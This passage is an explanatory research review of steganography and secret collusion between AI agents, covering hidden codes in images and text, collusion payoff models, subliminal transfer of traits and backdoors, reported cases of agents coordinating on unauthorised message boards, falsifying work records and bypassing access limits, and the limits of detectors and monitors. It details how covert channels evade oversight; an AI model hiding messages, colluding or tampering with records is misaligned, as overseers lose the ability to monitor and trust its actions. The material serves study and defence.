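It also matters whether the model has to invent the encoding itself. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) presents a protocol that hides one meaningful text inside another, such as a harsh criticism of a politician inside a tweet praising the same politician. The protocol works well even with open models of 8 billion parameters. Because it specifies how to encode the message, its success is little evidence of whether such a model could invent a code. But an agent that can run a small open model could use the protocol as a tool, and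 its own ability to hide messages would then hardly matter.

Native image generators produce a picture directly instead of writing code that describes it. There appears to be no published test of whether they can do what Fable did. Fable's results don't carry over to them, because the star code may need more precision than they have. Each star has to be within 2.5 units of its intended position on a scale from 30 to 160. If a generator's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units, about 21% of the stars would fall closer to the wrong letter, and all 40 would be right in fewer than one in 10,000 pictures.

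A coarser code could make up for poor control. If each star were either high or low, errors of 2 units would make no difference, but at five stars per letter, a 40-character message would need 200 stars. A native generator might manage to send a word or two this way, using stars or some other feature it controls reliably. Testing this would require repeating Fable's experiment with such a generator and measuring how accurately it places things and how natural the pictures look.

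### Codes that nobody arranged

Both sessions were the same model, so Fable's reader may have relied on a shared convention, or it may have solved each picture as a puzzle.

There is some evidence of a convention. Since Fable used height in 33 of 50 pictures, two sessions that each had to pick one of the five families would pick the same one about half the time. But they would also have to agree on the details, which varied. In the rows of buildings, taller shapes stood for later letters, but in the night sky, later letters were lower down.

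The puzzle is also easy to solve for anyone who suspects a code. Once a reader notices that the stars are at multiples of five units, it only has to find which position stands for a space and whether the alphabet runs up or down. If it treats the alphabet as a circle, there are 27 × 2 = 54 possibilities, and normally only one gives English. Astra's result supports this, since Astra tended to use other codes when writing but still read Fable's pictures at least about as well as Fable did.

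This limits what two models can do without a prior arrangement. The receiver can recognise the right reading because it makes sense, but so can a warden. Encrypting the message would stop the warden but require a shared key, and without one all 54 readings would look like gibberish to the receiver too.

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of shared conventions because it includes an overseer. The models described images in text and hid nothing in the images themselves. A sender and a receiver saw the same ten images in different orders. The sender invented a covert language and used it to describe one image, which the receiver had to identify. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

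In one condition the receiver had the sender's lexicon. In another it was told to use a covert language but had to invent its own from the same ten pictures. The overseer saw the pictures and the description, and treated the description as ordinary language. The table averages the team's results for GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral over national flags, everyday photographs and computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

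| Who reads the description | Same model as the sender | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver with the sender's lexicon | 71% | 60% |
| Receiver that invents its own lexicon | 56% | 23% |
| Overseer | 26% | 21% |

When a receiver had to invent its own lexicon, it did 30 percentage points better than the overseer if it was the same model as the sender, and only 2 points better if it was a different one. So these models did share conventions that nobody had arranged, but almost entirely with copies of themselves. (Each of the 81 results behind the table rests on 300 rounds, so chance cannot explain a difference of that size.)

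GPT-4o described a flag with yellow ovals in the middle of a light-blue field as "Plo Rond Cen". The last two words look like shortened forms of "round" and "centre", and a second copy of the model might well shorten words in a similar way, which may help it work out the meaning. People could use such clues too. In a test, 15 participants identified the right flag from GPT-4o's covert descriptions 31% of the time, compared with 53% for another copy of GPT-4o that didn't know the language either.

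The descriptions conveyed little information. If they always identified the right picture out of ten, each would convey 3.3 bits. At 56% accuracy, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine pictures, each conveys about 0.9 bits, and at 23% about 0.1. The models were also old, and newer ones might do better.

The descriptions wouldn't fool a warden for long, either. "Plo Rond Cen" is hard to understand, but it is plainly a code, so it has the same weakness as encryption in the prisoners' problem. The overseer's low score also depends on nobody having told it about the covert language. A warden who knows about the language and runs the same model as the sender can do what the receiver did, and should reach the same 56%.

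*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* describes a case where the text does look ordinary. One of its rules required the sender to encode the message in 8-bit binary but didn't specify how to put the ones and zeros into the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash often used word lengths, with an even number of letters for 0 and an odd number for 1. The words in "Take the early bus into town and relax" have 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters, which gives 01110011, the standard code for the letter s.

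The team found 158 texts that carried their message this way, 153 of them by Gemini. The team told the decoders that the message was in binary, but not to look at word lengths. Gemini recovered 157 of the 158 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. Across all six rules, the team found 706 texts with patterns of this sort that the instructions had not specified, and Gemini wrote 675 of them. The checking program missed these patterns at first. After the team added procedures for them, Gemini's share of verified messages rose from 43% to 71%.

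That looks like a convention that a model shares with itself, but differences in skill explain part of it. On the 72 texts used to study extraction, explaining how to find the symbols raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. Claude had apparently struggled mostly because it didn't know the convention, whereas GPT still struggled once it knew where to look.

*Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) finds that, for networks that hide one picture inside another, a single decoder can recover secrets hidden by different models. These networks may therefore have more in common than their designers intended, although the detection test on HiDDeN suggested that each encoder and decoder pair learns its own code. A vision model can then use the recovered picture to find the original in a collection, even when the secret is a sketch, a logo or a cartoon. Recovery is easier when the cover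 image has strong texture and the secret has weak texture. The paper presents this as an attack, which also works on AIRPNet, an image restoration method that relies on hidden pictures to protect privacy.

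## From a hidden message to secret coordination

Two models that can pass hidden messages to each other are not necessarily colluding. In nearly all experiments so far, the models hid information because a researcher told them to. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) sets out what else collusion requires.

### What secret collusion requires

They define collusion as coordination between agents that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. The collusion is secret if the agents communicate through hidden channels that look like innocent ones. The agents don't have to intend deception, because training on a badly specified objective can produce the same behaviour.

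A small model shows how. An agent that manages investments might have a score

J = g + h,

where g measures the return and h falls if the overseer catches the agent breaking a rule, such as a ban on sharing plans with a competitor's agent. Suppose honest work earns 10 points, collusion raises the return to 14, and the penalty is 6. Honest agents score 10, agents that collude openly score 14 − 6 = 8, and agents that collude undetected score 14. Training that rewards high scores therefore favours secret collusion. (Motwani and colleagues always rank honest work above open collusion, but that is true only if the penalty exceeds the gain, as it does here.)

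This model treats the hidden channel as perfectly reliable and perfectly safe. Suppose instead that a message gets through with probability s and that the overseer catches the agents with probability q. Secret collusion then beats honest work only if

4s > 6q.

With a perfect channel, collusion is worthwhile for the AI systems as long as the overseer catches fewer than two in three attempts. If the channel works only a quarter of the time, that threshold falls to one in six. Even overseers who rarely detect collusion can therefore discourage it by making the channel unreliable.

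The agents also need a shared code, with the same symbols and the same rules for encoding and decoding. Some methods also need a shared key or matching settings on both models. The agents have to settle all this without discussing it where the warden can read it. Ideally the code is common knowledge, which means that both agents know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. If Alice knows a star code but doesn't know whether Bob does, she has little reason to draw the stars. In practice a good guess may be enough, and in the model above a poor guess lowers s.

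The receiver also has to look for the message. The models that decoded Fable 5.1's drawings had been told to look for one, but an agent working on another task may not look.

Finally, hiding a message has to be better than sending it openly. Hidden channels carry less data and are more error-prone, so agents that are allowed to write to each other freely would gain from one only if an overseer reads the open channel and would object to the content.

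### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose a vision-language model detects a hidden watermark from another company's image generator and labels the picture as AI-made. One model has read a hidden signal from another, but this is not collusion, because the designers intended it. Two pricing agents could use the same mark and detector to collude by treating marked charts as a signal to raise prices and unmarked ones as a signal to wait. A warden who finds a hidden mark therefore still has to find out what the agents use it for.

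Jargon is harder to classify. Two purchasing agents that exchange thousands of messages may shorten their phrases until no outsider can follow them. But an overseer can see that the messages are in code and ask for an explanation, so the channel is obscure rather than hidden, as with GPT-4o's "Plo Rond Cen". Ordinary words with private meanings are more troublesome because they look innocent. One useful test is whether the agents would lose anything if the overseer had a glossary. They would if they were using the jargon to break a rule, but not if they were only saving space.

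Fable's drawings are steganography without collusion, because the researchers had asked for the hidden sentences and knew about them.

A hidden message can break the rules even when a user asks for it, because the user may not be the person who sets them. In Motwani and colleagues' main case study, GPT-4 worked as an investment adviser. It had inside information, instructions not to share it, and a warning that an overseer monitored its answers. It refused to give the user advice based on that information until the user supplied shared knowledge that the overseer seemed to lack. It then passed the information on covertly. The user wanted the message, but the company running the adviser had forbidden it. The team calls this secret collusion between a model and a human. The case does not fit a definition limited to AI agents, and because the study is qualitative, it does not estimate how often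 models would do the same.

### What GPT-4 could do

Motwani and colleagues also tested the separate skills that secret collusion would need. They used text tests to compare six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all of which are now old.

| Task | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| Choose the same simple encoding scheme as a copy of itself | about 56% |
| Choose the same complex scheme as a copy of itself | about 16% |
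| Write a matching encoding program | about 22% |
| Encode and decode text in Base64, a standard way to write data as characters | 92% |
| Encode and decode text with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet | 54% |
| Coordinate through altered text without the overseer noticing | about 26% |

Larger models generally did better, sometimes in sudden steps, and GPT-4 did markedly better than earlier models. The team also found signs that colluding models may gain on their overseers as both improve, even when the overseer is equally capable.

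The 56% match rate for simple schemes also helps the warden. If two copies choose independently, they match with probability Σp², where p is the probability of each scheme. For that sum to be 0.56, the most popular scheme must have a probability between 0.56 and √0.56 ≈ 0.75. A warden who has a copy of GPT-4 and always tries the most popular scheme would therefore be right at least as often as the receiver. For complex schemes, the same calculation puts the probability of the most popular one between 16% and 40%, so both the warden and the receiver would guess less reliably.

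The group test comes closest to actual collusion, and GPT-4 passed it 26% of the time. In the investment example, that success rate would be profitable only if the overseer caught fewer than about 17% of attempts, so at least three quarters of the failures would have to be misunderstandings rather than detections.

GPT-4 could encrypt messages with a shared key only when it had a tool that runs code. It could also produce valid couplings, the tables behind perfectly secure steganography, for up to about ten options. It could produce the most efficient kind of coupling for only two options, far fewer than the tens of thousands a language model has at each step. The team concluded that monitoring and standard security measures were probably enough to contain collusion between the models of the time, but that the jump in ability with GPT-4 made continued testing essential.

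Rippin, Marshall and Africa (2026) conclude in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the leading agents can now understand and build sophisticated steganographic schemes, and that the main barrier is that agents acting independently may not settle on compatible schemes, keys and settings.

### Hidden messages that training produced

A model that can hide messages when asked may never do so otherwise. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied whether rewards alone could lead a model to hide messages.

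They used two methods to elicit steganography in text. Gradient-based reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In-context reinforcement learning leaves the weights unchanged and adds feedback on the model's earlier attempts to the prompt, so that the model can adjust its next attempt. The second method matters for overseers because a model could learn a hidden code while in use, after its developer has finished training and testing it.

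Mathew and colleagues report the first demonstration that steganographic collusion between language models can arise unintentionally from misspecified rewards during training. The CycleGAN networks had learned a hidden code in images under similar conditions. However, the researchers designed their experiments to bring the behaviour out, so the results show that it can happen but provide little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary training.

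Mathew and colleagues tested two countermeasures and found that neither was fully effective. The first was passive oversight, in which a monitor reads what the models write. The second was paraphrasing, in which an intermediary rewords each message before the other model receives it.

Motwani and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to expect this of paraphrasing. Rewording an agent's message still leaves the agent a choice of what to say. Suppose an agent reports on three independent jobs that it can do in any order. Its choice among the six possible orders can carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and a paraphraser that keeps the report accurate will preserve that information. In general, the capacity that survives ideal paraphrasing is at most the entropy of the meaning, which measures how freely the agent can choose its content. A paraphraser could also change the content, but it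 would need to know the task well enough not to spoil the work.

### Traits that pass between models without a message

Behavioural traits can also pass between models unnoticed when no one has tried to send them and nothing rewards the models for communicating. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning.

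In their main experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a model with no favourite animal showed no comparable change.

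Worse traits can pass between models in the same way. The team trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, training known to make models behave badly in unrelated situations. They had this model generate numbers and removed any with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A copy of the original GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from well-behaved models.

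This resembles steganography because a person inspecting the numbers finds nothing wrong. But the first model was only continuing lists, and the second did not decode anything. When Cloud and colleagues put the same numbers into a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences did not change. The transfer would also be a very slow channel, because choosing one of ten favourite animals conveys only 3.3 bits and takes thousands of lists. Fable's night sky held about 190 bits in a single picture.

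The explanation lies in how training changes weights. Call the model that produces the data the teacher and the one that trains on them the student. Both start from the same weights, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ, towards owls. For an unrelated input x, let Jₓ be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output on x then differs from the original model's by about JₓΔ. A student that takes a small step to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JₓᵀJₓΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

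Δᵀ(JₓᵀJₓΔ) = ‖JₓΔ‖²,

which is a square and cannot be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways. A student with different starting weights has a different table, so the expression is no longer a square and the step may point anywhere. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a single small step. Real training takes many steps and learns from sampled words rather than exact outputs, so the proof does not guarantee the effect there.

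The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. A trait passed reliably only between models with the same initial weights. The only differently named models that influenced each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share theirs.

In later results, a shared base model helps transfer a great deal but does not seem strictly necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. Another copy of Qwen trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on them did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in both directions between small models of different sizes and families, if they split text into tokens in similar ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the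 signal depends largely on components specific to each model, which fits the weaker transfer from Qwen to Llama.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a form of training that takes less computation because it leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. In their experiments on open models, the transfer was weak when this addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student that had learned to favour wolves named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the prompt opened with the same standard instructions as in training, and in 12.9% without them. This is a serious objection to the experiments with open language models, but it doesn't explain Cloud and colleagues' result with a small image classifier.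 That network learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating its teacher's meaningless extra outputs on random noise. This worked when the two networks shared starting weights or had first learned to behave alike.

Two studies from November 2026 extend the work to larger models that handle images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained one teacher to always choose the panda from a pair of animal photographs and another to choose it half the time. Both teachers then counted the coloured shapes in pictures and gave eight numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as 25 to 49 for four shapes. The team trained one student on each teacher's numbers and offered both students photographs of six animals. The panda teacher's student chose the panda 40.4% of the time and the other student 30.5%. This gap was the largest they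 found, and it shrank to 1.6 points when the teachers sampled their numbers at random instead of always giving the most likely ones.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a student vision-language model only on number lists from a teacher model, then used the student to interpret prompts in an image generator. When the teacher loved cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. When the teacher loved a colour or an art style, the pictures barely changed. A teacher that hated cats also led to more cats, though the increase was smaller. The numbers passed on the topic but lost most of the attitude, which would be strange if they carried a message.

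In both studies, the numbers carried the trait. Hatami and colleagues trained their two students on identical pictures, and Amjith and colleagues' students saw no pictures during training. A model might similarly pick up a trait from pictures generated by another model, but neither experiment tested this. Both experiments also used LoRA, so they share the weakness that Nief and colleagues describe.

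Subliminal learning could still contribute to collusion. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that it can transfer a backdoor (a behaviour set off by a particular trigger) and a tendency to hack in a test environment, although the results depend heavily on the setup. A company that trains several models on the outputs of one could therefore give them similar habits without noticing. Those habits might include a preference for the same code, which would make it easier for the models to settle on one without discussion, but this is still speculation.

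### Coordination that nobody asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face without permission. The documented way they coordinated was through a message board they had improvised in a shared software repository. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

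This was collusion by Motwani and colleagues' definition, because the agents worked together to cheat on a test they should have taken separately. It was hardly steganography, because the messages were readable text in a place where they did not belong. The agents also had little need to disguise them. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had noticed an improvised board in late June and let the evaluation continue, while the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize its significance.

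The agents did try to conceal other things, but they tampered with records instead of hiding messages. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

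OpenAI traces its models' habit of coordinating to training, which had taught them to work together through an official tool. Its later review found that agents had, in rare cases, used improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. Mathew and colleagues had shown experimentally that badly chosen rewards can lead to covert communication. OpenAI's review documents a related effect in a real training programme, though the agents there did not disguise their messages.

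*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports a second case, about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the activity was on a little-used German wiki, where agents shared answers and ways around restrictions. Again, anyone who visited the site could read the posts. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) notes that the researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning and considered the agents' motives unresolved. OpenAI said it had not been able to review the findings before publication.

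Message boards for agents are not suspicious in themselves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, points out that Hugging Face runs shared boards where people can add their agents to a joint project. OpenAI's agents differed because nobody had allowed them to communicate this way.

Dellinger's report that agents encoded information in images during the break-in probably refers to an episode in OpenAI's account. In one run, an agent used an outside screenshot service to obtain data as a picture, which the agent then decoded. It later posted a report of its findings on the message board. The picture helped the agent get around limits on its internet access, but OpenAI does not describe the picture as a message to another agent.

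There is no known case of AI agents coordinating through images without being told to. METR warns that its data on the Hugging Face attack is missing a small fraction of the communication, so its investigation could not have completely ruled out such coordination. The nearest precedent is CycleGAN, whose networks hid data in street maps although nobody had designed them to. That fits much of Motwani and colleagues' definition, which does not require intent. But the two networks had trained together on a shared objective, and each could only turn one image into another.

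## Telling whether an image carries a hidden message

A warden who tests images for hidden messages can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm flags an innocent image, and a missed detection lets a stego image through. Most tests give each image a score, and the warden flags every image above some threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. Researchers often describe a detector by its average error at the best threshold,

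P_E = min ½ (P_FA + P_MD),

where P_FA is the share of innocent images it flags and P_MD the share of stego images it misses. An error of 50% is no better than guessing.

In 1933 Neyman and Pearson proved that, at any given false-alarm rate, a warden catches the most stego images by flagging those with the highest ratio P_S(x) / P_C(x), where P_S(x) and P_C(x) are the probabilities of image x with and without a message. This test requires knowing both probabilities, which nobody can write down for photographs, so wardens train detectors on examples instead.

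### How trained detectors work, and why they fail on new sources

To train a detector, researchers hide random messages in copies of ordinary images and train a classifier to tell the copies from the originals. The content of the picture gets in the way. A message may change a pixel by one brightness level, while the edge of a roof changes it by a hundred. It therefore helps to filter out the content first. One filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its eight neighbours, using the weights

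¼ × [−1, 2, −1; 2, −4, 2; −1, 2, −1].

The weights add up to zero, and the result is zero wherever the brightness is even or rises steadily. If Alice raises the middle pixel by one level, the result becomes −1. Filtering leaves mostly noise, which a detector can search for unusual patterns.

The noise also depends on the camera and on how software has processed the picture. Denoising makes the noise in neighbouring pixels more alike, and sharpening makes it less alike. A detector trained on one collection of images can therefore do badly on another, a problem known as cover-source mismatch.

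*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on pictures from three Flickr users, each with a different camera. The table gives the average error, in percent, for each way the team chose the training images.

| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same user's pictures | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Other pictures with the same JPEG settings | 38 | 33 | 46 |
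| A mixture of eight sources | 15 | 10 | 37 |
| Other pictures, processed to imitate the user's | 8–10 | 9–12 | 25–28 |

The same kind of detector went from almost perfect to little better than guessing on the Canon pictures. For the last row, the team used 500 unlabelled pictures from each user to estimate how that user had processed them. This helped a lot, but the warden had the advantage of knowing the hiding method and looking for large messages.

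### Detectors on generated images

AI-generated pictures are another unfamiliar source for a detector trained on photographs. In *How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*, Pristauz-Telsnigg tested detectors trained on real photographs on pictures from several diffusion models, with messages added by two standard adaptive methods. The error was often close to 50%. Retraining on generated pictures reduced it markedly, even for pictures from other generators. So a message added to a generated picture is not safe from a warden who has suitable training data.

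Messages hidden in the starting noise are harder to find. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography* that diffusion-based methods effectively counter traditional steganalysis. However, a warden can also test the noise itself.

In *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*, Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025) detected messages hidden by a method that uses a secret matrix to spread 16,384 bits over the starting noise. They treated the noise as a list of numbers and measured its length, the square root of the sum of the squares. This length varies a little around √16,384 = 128 for ordinary noise, but it is always exactly 128 with a hidden message, because the matrix rotates a list of +1s and −1s without changing its length.

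If the warden could recover the noise exactly, this would expose Alice almost every time. But running the generator backwards adds errors that make the difference harder to detect. In the recovered noise, the variance of the length was 5.5 for ordinary pictures and 4.9 for stego pictures. The test was wrong 48.4% of the time when given a single picture. The error fell to 34% with batches of 100 pictures that either all had messages or all had none, and to 30% when the team also used more diffusion steps, which recovered the noise more accurately.

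Levecque and colleagues repaired the method by giving each list a random length, drawn from the distribution for ordinary noise. The test's error rate returned to about 50%, and the receiver still recovered 97.5% of the bits. In *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes*, Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) also break earlier methods that distort the noise. They prove that no feasible test can detect their own method, which leaves the noise distribution unchanged. The sign method described earlier also avoids the length flaw, because only the signs of its numbers depend on the message.

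All these detectors would probably miss the message in Fable 5.1's night sky, because it is encoded in the heights of the stars and not in the noise. A vision-language model told to look for a code is a more promising detector. But the 78% and 88% success rates for reading Fable's drawings come from pictures that all held messages, so they don't measure how often such a model would find a message in a skyline that has none.

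### The limit on any detector

Better training can't always solve the problem. Any test divides all possible images into a set A that it flags and the rest, which it lets through. The false-alarm rate is P_C(A), the probability that an innocent image falls in A, and the share of messages caught is P_S(A), the probability that a stego image does.

Let δ be the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set of images at all. A is one such set, so

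P_S(A) ≤ P_C(A) + δ.

A detector's false-alarm rate and missed-detection rate satisfy P_FA + P_MD ≥ 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 11% of images that carry a message. To catch 95% of them, it must flag at least 85% of images without one.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, connects this limit to Cachin's criterion, which caps the relative entropy between cover and stego images at ε. By Pinsker's inequality,

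δ ≤ √(ε / 2).

If ε is 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than five percentage points. This limit holds however the warden chose A, so more computing power can't raise it. To exceed it, the warden needs more information, such as additional pictures from the same sender, the original image, or a record of what the sender and receiver did.

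### More pictures and the square root law

Most hiding methods change the statistics of an image slightly, and the traces add up. Suppose Alice changes a small fraction r of the n pixels in an image. The relative entropy is zero when r is zero and can never be negative, so for small r it typically grows with the square of r, at about cr² per pixel. The constant c is larger for methods that leave clearer traces. If the pixels are independent, the total is ncr², and keeping it below ε requires

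r ≤ √(ε / (cn)), so nr ≤ √(εn / c).

The number of changes Alice can safely make, nr, therefore grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, and the size of her message grows at roughly the same rate. This is called the square root law. If a picture of one million pixels can safely carry 1,000 bits, one of four million pixels can safely carry about 2,000, or half as many per pixel. The law doesn't apply to perfect hiding, which leaves no traces to add up.

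The same reasoning applies to a series of pictures, but Alice can hide more than the square root law suggests if some pictures hide changes better than others. In experiments by Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025, *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*), the safe payload for n pictures grew roughly as n^0.85, for up to 16,000 pictures. This means 100 times as many pictures can carry about 50 times as much, compared with 10 times under the square root law. The likely reason is that detectors barely respond to changes in some pictures. Alice can find these pictures with her own detector and put most of her message in them.

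Her advantage generally shrank when the warden used a different detector from hers, even if hers was the better one. A warden therefore has a good reason to keep the detector secret. (These results measure safety against particular detectors, so a better one might find traces in the pictures that now seem safe.)

A warden who tests a sender after every picture accumulates false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent tests, an innocent sender has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm in 100 tests. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, explain a remedy from the statistics of repeated testing. The warden starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by the ratio P_S(x) / P_C(x) for each new picture. For an innocent sender, each ratio averages 1, so the running product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching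 100, however many pictures arrive. The warden can therefore safely raise the alarm when the product reaches 100. This guarantee requires accurate probabilities, which are easier to get for a known image generator than for photographs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company screens one million images, 100 of which carry hidden messages. Its detector catches 95% of them and gives false alarms for 1% of innocent images. Few of the detectors in this section do that well. The result is

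- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms, and
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Of about 10,094 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred is real. For half to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis* (Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas, 2025) makes the same point about social networks, where the number of users and images and the variety of sources make it hard to identify who is hiding messages.

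A second test on the flagged images would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. In practice, an image with unusual noise may well cause false alarms in both tests.

Judging senders can help more than judging single images. If all 100 messages come from one account that sends nothing else, the detector flags about 95 of its 100 pictures, compared with about one in 100 for an innocent account. If 100 accounts each send one message among thousands of ordinary pictures, judging senders helps almost not at all.

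The example also shows why AUC is a poor guide for large-scale screening. AUC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, but the company can only use thresholds that produce very few false alarms. Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at those thresholds.

### What the warden can compare the picture with

*When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* (Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang, presented at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference) studies how much detection depends on the warden's access. The AI agents in the study exchange images and have the same decoder for turning latents into pixels. The sender slightly changes some numbers in a picture's latent. The receiver converts the picture back into a latent and reads the message from the changes. The two also share a seed, which serves as their key.

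The team used images from CIFAR-10, Caltech101 and the ImageNet family, with 1,000 images from the last. They tested two resolutions and three decoders, which were two versions of the Stable Diffusion decoder and one from the larger model SDXL. When the changes to the image were moderately strong, the receiver recovered more than 97% of the bits. Stronger changes also survived common processing, such as compression and screenshots.

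*When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* also reports that a receiver with a different but compatible version of the Stable Diffusion decoder recovered 99% to 100% of the bits. Two agents therefore don't need identical software, which matters because many image tools are built on the same few open models. But they still need the seed, and the experiment didn't test whether agents would agree on one or think of the method themselves.

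The team then compared seven detectors with four levels of access. Those that had only the pixels reached an AUC of at most 0.61, slightly better than guessing. Those that could compare the picture with a reference reached 1.00. On their poster, Ge-Wang and colleagues conclude that discovery depends on what the monitor can access, and they ask developers who claim that a system of agents is safe to state what access their monitor had. In a companion paper, *Round-Trip Latent Geometry in Diffusion VAEs Enables Covert Channels*, they argue that monitors need to examine latents as well as pixels.

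The 0.61 applies to the detectors the team tried and isn't a proven limit. A detector trained on many examples from the same source might do better, since the changes do alter the picture. The 1.00 is unsurprising when the warden has the original.

A warden will sometimes have a reference copy of the picture. If an agent edits or forwards a picture from a company's own files, the company can compare the result with its stored copy. If the agent requests a picture from a generator that the company runs, the company can save the output before the agent receives it. In both cases, the warden has to allow for legitimate processing, because resizing or compressing a picture changes most of its pixels.

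A picture from outside may come without a reference copy, and a generated picture has no original. Even full access to the generator may not provide a message-free version for comparison. If Alice put her message into the starting noise, running the generator again with the same noise produces the same picture, including the message. Fable's night sky has no message-free original either. An overseer can read its drawing code, but the code lists the same star heights that anyone can measure in the picture.

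### Watching what the receiver does

A hidden message is only useful if it changes what the receiver does. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, base a definition on this idea. They measure what a message is worth to a model by how much better the model does on a task when it has the message. They then compare the receiver with a trusted monitor of similar ability that doesn't know the code:

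steganographic gap = worth to the receiver − worth to the monitor.

A message counts as steganographic if the gap is positive. This test doesn't require a model of what innocent messages look like, so in principle it can expose even perfectly hidden messages.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to keep notes on a series of coin flips, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The notes raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points but raised that of a monitor that didn't know the code words by only about 4 points, so about 92% of their value was hidden from the monitor. A monitor that had learned "Sun" and "Moon" but not "East" and "West" gained 37 points, which left 29% hidden.

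The gap also depends on which task the overseer tests. The team encoded the words in a model's reasoning with ROT13, a simple letter cipher that leaves numbers unchanged. On maths problems the gap stayed near zero, because the monitor could still use the numbers. When the task was to find remarks about being tested, the gap rose sharply. An overseer who tests the wrong task would therefore miss the message. The gap also depends on the monitor's ability. A weak monitor can benefit more than the receiver from perfectly legible notes, which makes the gap negative.

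Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the method. The overseer has to be able to intercept a message and show it to both models, observe their responses without real-world consequences, and see the effect during the test. The method would miss an agent that acts on a picture a month after receiving it.

The experiments used text that a model wrote for itself, but the same comparison could work for pictures passed between agents. Fable's night sky would be steganographic by this definition if the monitor took it for a landscape, but not if the monitor looked for a code and read it as well as the receiver did.

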